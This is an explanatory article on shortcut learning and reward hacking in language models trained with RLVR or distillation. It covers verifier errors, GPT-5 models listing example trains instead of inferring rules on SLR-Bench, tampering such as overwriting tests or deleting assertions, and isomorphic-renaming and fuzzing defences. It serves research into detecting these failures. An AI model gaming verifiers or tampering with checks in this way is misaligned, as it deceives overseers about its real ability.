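# Shortcut learning in language models trained on a teacher's outputs or a verifier's rewards

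## What a shortcut is and how training can produce one

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system satisfies its training signal by a method its designers did not intend. This method, called a shortcut, works under the training conditions but fails under some changes that leave the intended task the same. For example, an animal photo classifier that has learned to identify cows by detecting grass will label most cows correctly, because most photographed cows stand on grass, but it will miss a cow on a beach.

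Language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They learn to work through problems largely by imitating solutions written by a stronger model, the teacher, or by making their own attempts and receiving a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts the answer. Matching the teacher and earning the reward are both proxies for general reasoning, which is much harder to measure. A model can do either without learning to reason generally.

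### Imitating a teacher

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict given example texts token by token. When a teacher model wrote the texts, the procedure is a form of distillation, the training of a student model on a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. A typical example holds a problem, a trace (the intermediate text that the teacher wrote before its final answer) and the answer. For a problem $x$ and a teacher's text $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

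$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which amounts to raising the probability that the student gives to each next token of the teacher's text.

That sum includes every token as a target, without distinguishing the ones that carry the argument. In a hypothetical trace of 200 tokens, 10 might hold the arithmetic, while the rest are restatement, layout and phrases like "let me check that". This filler makes up 95% of the terms, so a student can lower its loss considerably by imitating the teacher's style. The imbalance shrinks during training because easy tokens soon contribute little loss, and most of the remaining loss comes from hard ones. But a student can learn to predict even a hard token from the wrong information, such as a similar problem it has memorised. It also always sees the teacher's correct preceding steps during training, whereas at test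 time it has only its own.

### Rewarding the answers a verifier accepts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model samples answers, a verifier scores them, and training pushes the model towards the ones the verifier accepts. The model needs no example solutions to copy. A verifier is a program or model that takes a problem and an answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. In mathematics it typically compares the final answer with a key, and in programming it runs the code against tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the term and the DeepSeek-R1 model made the approach popular.

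DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which remains common. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts, or rollouts. The verifier gives rollout $i$ a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm converts that into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The same advantage applies to the whole rollout, so here too filler and argument get the same signal. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation, and another, DAPO, discards groups in which every rollout got the same reward, because they provide no training signal.

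A verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model doing the same job produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. If the designer wanted valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps also counts as a false positive.

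The harm a verifier's error does depends heavily on whether the model can learn to provoke it. If a verifier accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho^-$, and these probabilities depend only on whether the answer is right, the expected reward is $\rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$, where $r^*$ is the reward an exact verifier would give. Subtracting the group mean removes the first term and leaves the correct signal scaled by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which is 70% when the error rates are 20% and 10%. Such random errors mostly slow learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) plants errors in an arithmetic verifier and contrasts random errors with systematic ones, which follow from some property of the problem or the output. If the property belongs to the output, a model can learn to produce it.

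In an invented example, a model writes eight rollouts for one problem. Two use correct reasoning, three use a shortcut that a lenient verifier accepts, and three fail under any verifier. The lenient verifier gives five rewards of 1, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. With a strict verifier that rejects the shortcut, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

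| Rollouts (invented) | Number | Advantage, lenient verifier | Advantage, strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 2 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Shortcut | 3 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Failed attempt | 3 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

Under the lenient verifier, the shortcuts receive three fifths of the upward push. The training reward, which is the score from the verifier used in training, is 0.625, while the true reward, which is the strict verifier's score for the same outputs, is 0.25. The difference, 0.375, is the reward gap. If training continues until all eight rollouts pass, most of them by the shortcut, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so nothing moves the model back towards correct reasoning.

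Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ran something close to this with a real but small model, Qwen2-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. The task was to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint passed the check but failed the task. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

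Correct answers and copied hints earned equal rewards throughout, so the near-extinction of the correct ones needs an explanation. Moya and colleagues derive one for an idealised version of training with exact gradients and a verifier that never rejects a right answer. Let $p$ be the probability of acceptance, $q$ the share of accepted answers that are errors, and $z$ the log of the odds of an accepted error against a correct answer. For correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make each group likelier. Then

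$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\right].$$

The term with $q$ is never negative, and at fixed directions it grows with the errors' share, because errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are. The other term can have either sign. It is positive when the step that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours errors over correct answers. If it is negative enough, the errors' share falls. The outcome depends heavily on the starting mixture. In simulations of a much simpler learner, correctness rose throughout when errors initially made up a tenth of the accepted answers, rose and then fell when they made up three tenths, and fell from the start when they made up half.

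### From image features to verifiers and teachers

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) attributes a scattered set of machine failures to shortcuts, which it defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder test conditions. One example is a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. Psychologists knew about the problem long before neural networks existed. The paper describes rats that seemed to distinguish the walls of a maze by colour but were actually smelling the paint.

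The clearest demonstration in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a toy example in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on an in-distribution test, where the problems are drawn like the training problems. Distinguishing them requires an out-of-distribution test, where the problems differ from the training problems in a stated way.

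Shortcuts also occur outside image classification. Geirhos and colleagues describe a language model, BERT, that beat chance at picking the right line of argument by spotting the word "not", and a program that avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game. The Tetris program exploited a gap in the reward rather than a pattern in the data, and a model trained with RLVR can likewise exploit whatever the verifier fails to check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, use the term "reward shortcut" for cases where an output passes the check without containing the rule that the task asked for. When a model learns from a teacher's outputs, it can instead pick up any length, wording or layout that goes along with good solutions. An image classifier like the one trained on stars and moons learns from a fixed set of pictures, whereas a model in reinforcement learning writes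 its own training data, so a rewarded shortcut produces more examples of itself.

### Why the training score cannot tell two policies apart

A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. If two policies give the same answers to every training problem, they earn the same training score, even if they would answer other problems differently. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for verifiers. They consider two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. The prompts, outputs, rewards and gradients follow the same distribution in both worlds, because correctness affects training only through the verifier. Any alarm computed from those records therefore goes off equally often in both. More records of the same kind do not help, but independent information about correctness does. When the experimenters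 revealed the true correctness of a random quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the updates accordingly, the digit model ended at 95.2% correct instead of 2.2%.

A second experiment has no verifier errors. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that mixes two policies, each of which succeeds where the other fails. They labeled easy multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with the label placed before the question. One policy, Alice, answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other, Bob, does the reverse. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on 1,500 transcripts, half from each policy, until it began its answers as Alice or as Bob with roughly equal probability.

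They then ran reinforcement learning only on questions with label A, rewarding the correct answer but not the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. On the same kind of questions, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and the accuracy results were reversed. In both cases, someone who measured accuracy only under the label used in training would have seen steady improvement.

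The effect also appeared in several variations of the experiment. With Gemma 3 27B, a much larger model, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 91.8% on the trained label and fell from 44.3% to zero on the other. Another variation had no labels and used reading-comprehension and science questions as the two distributions. Training on the reading-comprehension questions raised accuracy on them from 17.2% to 34.3% and lowered accuracy on the science questions from 36.5% to zero. In a third variation, one policy wrote its traces in English and the other in Chinese, and the refusals in the training examples kept a coherent trace and changed only the final answer. Reinforcement learning selected the Chinese policy along with its refusals, though the reward did not depend on the language.

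This is an existence proof, and the construction is artificial. The experimenters put both policies into the model by hand and did not include a third policy that answers under both labels. Such a policy would have earned as much as Alice on A, so reward alone could not have selected it over Alice. The outcome would depend partly on their starting shares. In a mathematical model with fixed policies and trainable weights, Barzdukas and colleagues show that when two policies both earn the maximum reward, the one that starts out more likely pulls further ahead under ordinary gradient ascent. Under a different update rule, the natural gradient, the ratio between the two stays constant.

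A rising training score usually reflects both real learning and exploitation of the verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks both in models trained with another language model as the verifier. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark independent of the training verifier, the score of the model trained against a weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong verifier, the score was still improving at the last checkpoint.

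### What internalised reasoning means as a test result

"Internalised reasoning" could refer to many things inside a network, but its operational meaning is performance that holds up under a stated set of changes that a solver of the intended task should be able to handle. Experimenters can make these changes in three places.

To test for a shortcut, researchers can change the verifier, keeping the outputs and scoring them again with a stricter or exact check. Helff and colleagues do this by renaming the objects in a logic problem, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a set-up in which a degraded verifier trains the model while an exact one scores every rollout. Researchers can also change the problem, for example by moving the star to another corner or replacing label A with label B. Or they can cut the trace short, scramble it or swap it for another, and see whether the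 answer, or the benefit of training on such traces, changes. In each case, it is an open question whether the trace records the computation behind the answer, even when the text is fluent.

Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that the changes in the test set would break. Moving the stars and moons exposes a rule based on position, but a rule that counts white pixels would still pass and would fail only when the sizes change.

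A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because a shortcut and a lack of ability can produce the same low score. Telling them apart requires evidence that the model can do the task when the shortcut gives no advantage. Such evidence exists for the Alice model, which answered 63% of the questions under one label and none under the other. The original Gemma model scored 65.1% before this training. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that systems using shortcuts do learn and generalise, but in a direction nobody intended. Exploiting a verifier can also take ability, because reinforcement learning amplifies only outputs the model already samples occasionally. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce the output that fools a verifier cannot exploit it.

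The line between the two may also move during training. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) compares models trained in a clean environment with models trained in a flawed one until they earned more reward than the clean models. It concludes that the models trained in the flawed environment learned the loophole and lost their reasoning ability. Their poor performance afterwards does not quite prove that they lost it, because they may still have the ability without using it, as the Alice model did under label B.

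A model tampers when it interferes with the checker. Helff and colleagues list the usual forms in programming tasks as overwriting the tests, altering the scoring function, deleting assertions and ending the program early. Writers often use "reward hacking" for both tampering and shortcuts, but a shortcut leaves the checker unchanged and passes because of what the check omits. Gupta and Joshi list access that lets the model alter the verifier as a separate source of error from wrong answer keys, faulty answer extraction and weak checks. A stricter check can remove a shortcut, but it does little to stop a model that can rewrite the check.

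## Logic rules about trains: listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Inductive reasoning means inferring a general rule from examples. Helff and colleagues looked for shortcuts in it because a list of the examples can pass the same check as a rule. They gave language models descriptions of trains, some labelled eastbound and some westbound, and asked for a rule that explained the labels. Some models, mostly small ones made by OpenAI, often listed the eastbound trains instead.

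### A checker that accepts a list

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that a program generates. As Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) explain in *SLR*, the program picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a long car", makes up trains at random and labels each one by the rule. The model sees the trains and their labels but not the rule. A minimal example from the later paper has two trains:

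| Train | Its car | Colour of the car | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| train0 | car0 | red | eastbound |
| train1 | car1 | blue | westbound |

The model answers in Prolog, a programming language for logic. A general rule for these trains would be

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

where ":-" means "if" and capital letters stand for any object. Any train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The shortcut just repeats the labels:

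```
eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).
```

A checker cannot simply compare the answer with the hidden rule, because there are many ways to write the same rule. It tests the labels instead. Let $B$ be the facts about the trains and $H$ the model's answer. Let $E^+$ hold the statement "this train is eastbound" for every eastbound train, and $E^-$ the same statement for every westbound train. The checker accepts $H$ if

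$$B \cup H \models q \ \text{ for every } q \in E^+ \quad\text{and}\quad B \cup H \not\models q \ \text{ for every } q \in E^-,$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies". Prolog treats anything it cannot prove as false. From the general rule, it can prove that train0 is eastbound, since car0 is red, and it cannot prove the same of train1. The list gives the same result, because it states outright that train0 is eastbound and contains nothing that would make train1 eastbound. Helff and colleagues call this extensional verification. It considers only which labels an answer assigns to the given examples.

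The SLR-Bench prompt is stricter than this check. It requires a rule that begins "eastbound(Train) :-", uses only the listed properties and is as short as possible. A plain list of trains breaks the required form, but GPT-5 mini gave one on problem 685, stating as separate facts that train0 through train9 were eastbound. On problem 686, GPT-5 put a list inside a rule, which said that a train is eastbound if it has the car named car0_1, or another named car, and so on through the eastbound trains. Helff and colleagues find this version more worrying because it looks like a proper rule, and they suggest that training may push models to conceal the exploit. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires this form. A model that has only a list and must write it as a rule will end up with something like this, which breaks only the request for the shortest rule.

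### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues introduce Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which checks the same output twice, first on the original trains and then on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1. The colours, other attributes and labels don't change, so the two tasks are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. The red-car rule still labels every train in the copy correctly. The list includes only train0 and train1, which aren't in the copy, so Prolog can't use it to prove that t1 is eastbound.

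Let $\Phi$ be a one-to-one renaming of the objects, $\mathcal{T}$ the original task and $\mathcal{T}^\Phi$ the renamed one. Let $V(H, \mathcal{T})$ be 1 if the checker accepts $H$ on $\mathcal{T}$ and 0 otherwise. The answer $H$ is a shortcut if

$$V(H, \mathcal{T}) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad V(H, \mathcal{T}^\Phi) = 0.$$

A general rule that passes the first check must also pass this test, because logical implication does not depend on what the objects are called. If $B \cup H$ implies $q$, then the renamed $B$ and $H$ together imply the renamed $q$, and the same holds for "does not imply". A rule written only with variables and attributes contains no object names, so renaming leaves it unchanged and the checker reaches the same result in both tasks. The model answers only once and never sees the renamed task, so luck in sampling cannot explain a difference between the two results. The test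 also works on closed models, because it needs no access to the model's weights or trace.

### How often models listed the trains

SLR-Bench has 20 difficulty levels with 50 test tasks each, grouped into four tiers of 250 tasks: basic, easy, medium and hard. A level 1 task has two trains with one car each and a hidden rule with one condition. A level 20 task has 32 trains with five or six cars each and a rule with five conditions. Helff and colleagues ran each model once on all 1,000 tasks and counted a solution as genuine if it passed the check after renaming. GPT-5 mini appears three times in their results because they tested it at three reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

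| Model | RLVR in training | Genuine solutions, hard tier | Shortcuts, hard tier | Shortcut share of accepted answers, hard tier | Shortcuts, all tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 1 | 1% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 44% | 59 | 35% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 23% | 18 | 24% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 8% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
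| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 184 | 96% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | about 58% | 13 |
| Olmo 3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Olmo 3 7B | yes | 0% | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B, 14B) | no | 2–7% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat version | presumed not | 14% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo | presumed not | 0–2% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

GPT-5 mini at high effort found genuine rules for 110 of 250 hard tasks (44%) and produced 59 shortcuts. An extensional checker would accept all 169 of these answers, and 35% of them would be shortcuts. GPT-5 nano found seven or eight genuine rules and produced 184 shortcuts, so about 96% of its accepted answers would be shortcuts. The share for Olmo 3.1, an open model, is based on only about a dozen accepted answers.

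An extensional checker would reverse the ranking of the GPT-5 models on the hard tier. GPT-5 nano would score about 77%, GPT-5 mini at high effort 68% and GPT-5 50%. After renaming, they score 3%, 44% and 50%.

### Task difficulty and reasoning effort

Of the 500 shortcuts in the table, 459 came from levels 11 to 20. The pattern holds without GPT-5 nano, with 128 of the remaining 132 shortcuts coming from those levels. Helff and colleagues suggest that models fall back on listing the examples when finding the rule becomes too demanding. This is plausible because a list needs only 16 entries even at level 20, whereas the number of possible rules grows steeply with each added condition and attribute.

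But harder tasks also give a model more opportunities to take shortcuts, because a model that has found the rule doesn't need to list the examples. A fairer measure is the number of shortcuts divided by the number of tasks for which the model found no genuine rule. For GPT-5 nano, this rate is 57% on the easy tier, 67% on the medium tier and 76% on the hard tier. At high effort, GPT-5 mini's rate rises from 35% on the medium tier to 42% on the hard tier, while at medium effort it falls from 11% to 9%. So shortcuts increase mostly because the models fail to find the rule more often, while their tendency to list the examples after failing changes much less.

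Reasoning effort has a clearer effect on GPT-5 mini. It produced no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. More effort also produced more genuine rules and fewer failures. Among the hard tasks without a genuine solution, the share answered with a list rose from zero to 9% and then 42%. Helff and colleagues conclude that extra computation may go into finding shortcuts as well as reasoning. They also observe that shortcuts cluster among the answers with the most tokens, but this adds little evidence because harder tasks generally draw longer answers.

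The effect of effort does not hold for every model. The same group at TU Darmstadt, AIML-TUDA, maintains a larger set of results in its *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which had 56 entries by July 2026. GPT-5 nano has 70 shortcuts there at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, has 4, 57 and 11, while its genuine accuracy over all tiers rises from 44% to 55% and then 68%. When its effort went from medium to high, that model more often found the rule instead of listing the examples.

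### Training the same model with each verifier

Comparing finished models cannot isolate the verifier's effect, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one open model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, the Olmo 3 7B reasoning model before its reinforcement learning stage. Both runs used the Olmo 3 recipe and SLR-Bench tasks for about 500 steps. The only difference was the verifier that supplied the reward. One run used the extensional verifier, and the other used the isomorphic verifier, which checks the answer after renaming.

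The experimenters tracked both scores in both runs, with a maximum reward of 10. In the run with the extensional verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and they finished about 3.5 points apart. If each answer earned either 10 or 0, about 35% of the answers were shortcuts at the end. In the run with the isomorphic verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

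This is good evidence that a verifier that accepts lists can train a model to write them, and that checking after renaming removes the incentive. The late start is consistent with the model rarely writing lists at first. The isomorphic score levelled off but did not collapse, so the model seems to have kept finding the rules it could already find and started writing lists as well. In Moya and colleagues' digit experiment, by contrast, the shortcut almost entirely replaced the correct answers.

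Helff and colleagues report only one run for each verifier, with a fairly small model and one kind of task, and they note that larger models might behave differently. A model that shows no gap also has not necessarily learned to find harder rules. Helff, Omar and colleagues had earlier used GRPO to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on SLR-Bench. Its accuracy rose from zero to 84% on the basic tier and 27% on the easy tier, but they stopped training at level 7 because the reward collapsed.

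### Whether RLVR explains the lists in finished models

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts are specific to reasoning models trained with RLVR. All 500 shortcuts in their table come from models they place in that group. But 487 of them come from OpenAI's models, including 368 from GPT-5 nano, and Helff and colleagues only presume how OpenAI trained those models.

The comparison group is also weak. Helff and colleagues class only three of its models, the Ministral models, as reasoning models, and only 47% to 61% of those models' answers were valid Prolog. An invalid answer fails both checks, so it can't count as a shortcut. The 14B model gave about 500 valid answers, of which about 410 were genuine solutions to basic and easy tasks. That leaves at most 90 valid answers for the 500 medium and hard tasks. About 60 of these were genuine solutions, so at most about 30 could have been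 lists. The GPT-4 models are more informative, because practically all their answers were valid and they wrote wrong rules where GPT-5 nano wrote lists. However, they also write far less before answering, so comparing them with GPT-5 nano cannot separate the effect of RLVR from that of long reasoning.

The Olmo models are the best test among the finished models because their training is openly documented. The 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3 both went through RLVR, and neither produced a shortcut, so RLVR is not enough by itself to produce them. Olmo 3.1 32B had the same kind of training for longer and produced 13. If the two 32B models had the same underlying rate, the chance of all 13 shortcuts coming from one of them would be about 1 in 4,000. The difference is probably real, but the comparison covers only two models, and Olmo 3.1's rate is still only 1.3%.

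Results for newer and additional models on AIML-TUDA's leaderboard make it look less likely that RLVR causes shortcuts in general. OpenAI's models, including the GPT-OSS series, produced 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts recorded there. Apart from the GPT-5 models, o3 Mini produced the most, with 140. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5, which are reasoning models from other developers and very probably also had some reinforcement learning, produced none. Gemini 3 Flash also produced none, although it found genuine rules for 54% of the hard tasks, more than any other entry. GPT-5.4 Mini, the most recent OpenAI model on the leaderboard, produced none either. The leaderboard has no models from Anthropic. These results suggest that the cause lies in how a particular group of OpenAI models was trained. It might well be weak checks on some of their training tasks, but outsiders cannot confirm this.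 The leaderboard comes from the group that made the original claim, so it adds evidence but is not an independent replication.

A few models outside OpenAI took between one and three shortcuts each. Among them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama 70B, a distilled student, took two. Such small counts may reflect isolated mistakes, such as a rule that accidentally names one car.

The finished models received no reward during the test, so any lists they gave there must have come from a habit learned in earlier training or a loose reading of the instructions. It is doubtful that the scoring program behind the original SLR-Bench results accepted lists. The formula that Helff, Omar and colleagues published accepts them, and they describe their checker as perfect. But in their results GPT-5 nano scored 2% on the hard tier, when it would have scored 77% if lists had been accepted. Its token count and cost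 match those in the later paper, which suggests that both papers scored the same answers. Helff, Omar and colleagues also report that answers with a particular object in the head of the rule, the part before "if", never passed. If so, the original program already rejected such lists, and training against it would not have rewarded a model for writing them.

Helff and colleagues also claim that the lists do not come from a failure of understanding. They describe the larger models' lists as a deliberate fallback and suggest that the smaller models have a weaker grasp of the task. Outputs alone can't establish this, and the researchers acknowledge that their test cannot show whether a shortcut is an explicit strategy. GPT-5 nano can write a proper rule, since it did so on 99% of basic tasks and 74% of easy ones. But there is little sign that it could have found the rules for the hard tasks,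 where its genuine accuracy was 1%, 3% and 4% as effort increased. Most of its lists probably replaced wrong answers.

The hard tasks have rules that a program can find. In *ReaComp* (2026), which turns language models' reasoning into conventional search programs, one such program solved 30% to 50% of the tasks at levels 16 to 20. The program tries short rules before longer ones and stops at the first length where a rule fits all the trains.

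### Wrong rules that survive renaming

Renaming catches only answers that depend on the names of objects. Suppose the hidden rule for eastbound trains is "has a long car", and all the eastbound trains shown have long red cars while the westbound ones have short blue cars. The rule "has a red car" also fits every label, and it still fits after renaming because the colours have not changed. A new train with a long blue car would show that this rule is wrong.

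| Answer (invented task) | Original trains | Renamed trains | New trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of the eastbound trains | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| "Has a red car" | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| "Has a long car" | accepted | accepted | accepted |

Coincidences like this become less likely as the number of trains grows. If an irrelevant property holds for each train independently with probability one half, it matches the labels of $n$ trains with probability $2^{-n}$. That is 1 in 64 for the six trains at level 6 and about 1 in 4 billion for the 32 trains at level 20. A solver can consider many properties, so the chance that at least one fits is higher. Levels 1 to 5 largely avoid the problem because the generator makes the eastbound and westbound trains nearly identical except in the attributes that the hidden rule uses.

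A long rule can get around this limit by listing each eastbound train's particular combination of attributes, joined with "or", instead of its name. At the upper levels, each train has several cars with many attributes, so nearly every train is likely to have a unique description, and such a list would nearly always be possible. Helff, Omar and colleagues found that 20% of outputs across all models had eight or more conditions, and that 14% of those outputs passed. Some of the passing rules may be roundabout versions of the right rule, while others may fit only the trains shown. The genuine solutions in the later paper could therefore include some attribute lists.

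Testing on trains the model has not seen would detect both coincidences and attribute lists. These trains are easy to produce, because the generator keeps the hidden rule and can use it to label any number of them. A rule that mislabels a share $\varepsilon$ of new trains labels all $n$ of them correctly with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For an error rate of 5% and 100 new trains, this probability is about 0.6%.

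A rule that fails on held-out trains is wrong, but the model may not have taken a shortcut to reach it. In the invented task, "has a red car" is as short as the hidden rule and fits the trains shown equally well, so even a perfect reasoner could choose it. Before testing a model, a tester could search for other rules that fit the trains shown and discard the task as ambiguous if one is as short as the hidden rule.

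Helff, Omar and colleagues made a larger change in SLR-Homes, which keeps the same kind of task but replaces the trains with houses that have different properties. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the hidden rules of train tasks, without reinforcement learning, and its accuracy on houses rose from 10% to 42%. Listing trains would not help with houses, but part of the gain may come from writing better Prolog, because the training also raised the share of valid answers on the train tasks from 80% to 100%.

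Developers can also look for flaws in the verifier before training. AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)* is a public tool for the renaming test, and SLR-Bench now includes both checking programs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing verifiers, including test suites for code, by running them on many generated answers to find wrong ones that they accept. For the train task, a list of names would be an obvious answer to try, but a list of attributes is easier to overlook, and renaming the objects would not reveal it.

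## Format instructions: scores on familiar and unfamiliar constraints

People often attach conditions to their requests to a chat assistant, such as a maximum length, a word to include or a particular layout. Researchers call these constraints, and a short program can check many of them. Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A program checking this constraint returns 1 if no word repeats and 0 otherwise, whether or not the text is a recipe.

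A model that has learned to follow constraints in general should be able to follow kinds of constraints it has never trained on. Testing this requires replacing the whole set of verifiers while keeping the skill the same, which is a much larger change than renaming the trains in a logic problem.

### From 25 kinds of constraint to 58 new ones

The usual test of how well models follow format instructions is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark with 25 constraint templates. One template limits the answer to at most N sentences, with N set by each prompt. By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to these templates. To test this, they built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new constraints and a program to check each one.

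IFBench has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. Most start from a real user's request, taken from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Human annotators confirmed that each constraint made sense for its request. The new constraints include using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, writing two statements for every question, and copying the words between two positions in the prompt.

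The released version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models at the time, also scored below 50% on IFBench.

### Training on more constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues wrote another 29 constraints for training, called IFTrain. To make a training prompt, they took a request from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data and added constraints from IFTrain and IFEval, avoiding contradictory combinations. They trained with GRPO, and the reward for an answer was a weighted sum of its checks. The main run started from Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but before Tülu's own RLVR stage. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column below, uses a language model to judge ordinary chat answers.

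| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8% | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Released version, after Tülu's own RLVR | 82.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| After SFT, DPO and the new constraint training | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |

After the same training, the Qwen2.5 7B base model scored 87.8% on IFEval and 53.7% on IFBench. It had no chat training beforehand, so it has no earlier scores for comparison. The chat version rose from 31.3% to 45.9% on IFBench.

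The paper's text and tables give slightly different IFBench scores. The trained Tülu model scores 45.9% in the text and 44.6% in the tables, and the trained Qwen base model scores 54.7% in the text and 53.7% in the tables. The 45.9% may have come from the wrong column, since it is also the trained Qwen chat model's score. The text also measures Tülu's improvement from the released version, although training started from the DPO version. Measured from the DPO version, the gains are 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench.

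Part of the IFBench gain probably comes from training on constraints that closely resemble the test constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the IFTrain and IFBench constraints as separate, but both sets include placing a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence. IFTrain also has a constraint that requires one palindrome, while IFBench has one that requires ten. Both sets require copying a span of text, which IFTrain defines by character positions and IFBench by word positions. The trained model's IFBench score therefore doesn't purely measure performance on unfamiliar constraints.

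Several smaller experiments varied the training data:

- **Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though the test prompts never have more than three.
- **Familiar templates.** The experimenters added between 5 and 25 IFEval templates to the 29 from IFTrain. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less.
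- **Ranges of values.** They also trained on numbers outside the range used in the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test had limits of 1 to 20. This consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test range. A wider range that included the test range did about as well as the test range itself, and often better.
- **Missing categories.** Leaving out all length constraints or all keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out letter case or format made little difference.

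Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with further DPO on the same 31,751 prompts, starting from the DPO version of Tülu. GRPO's advantage was almost entirely on the familiar constraints. It scored 89.7% on IFEval, against 79.7% for further DPO. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference well within the noise for 300 prompts.

### Unfamiliar constraints or harder ones

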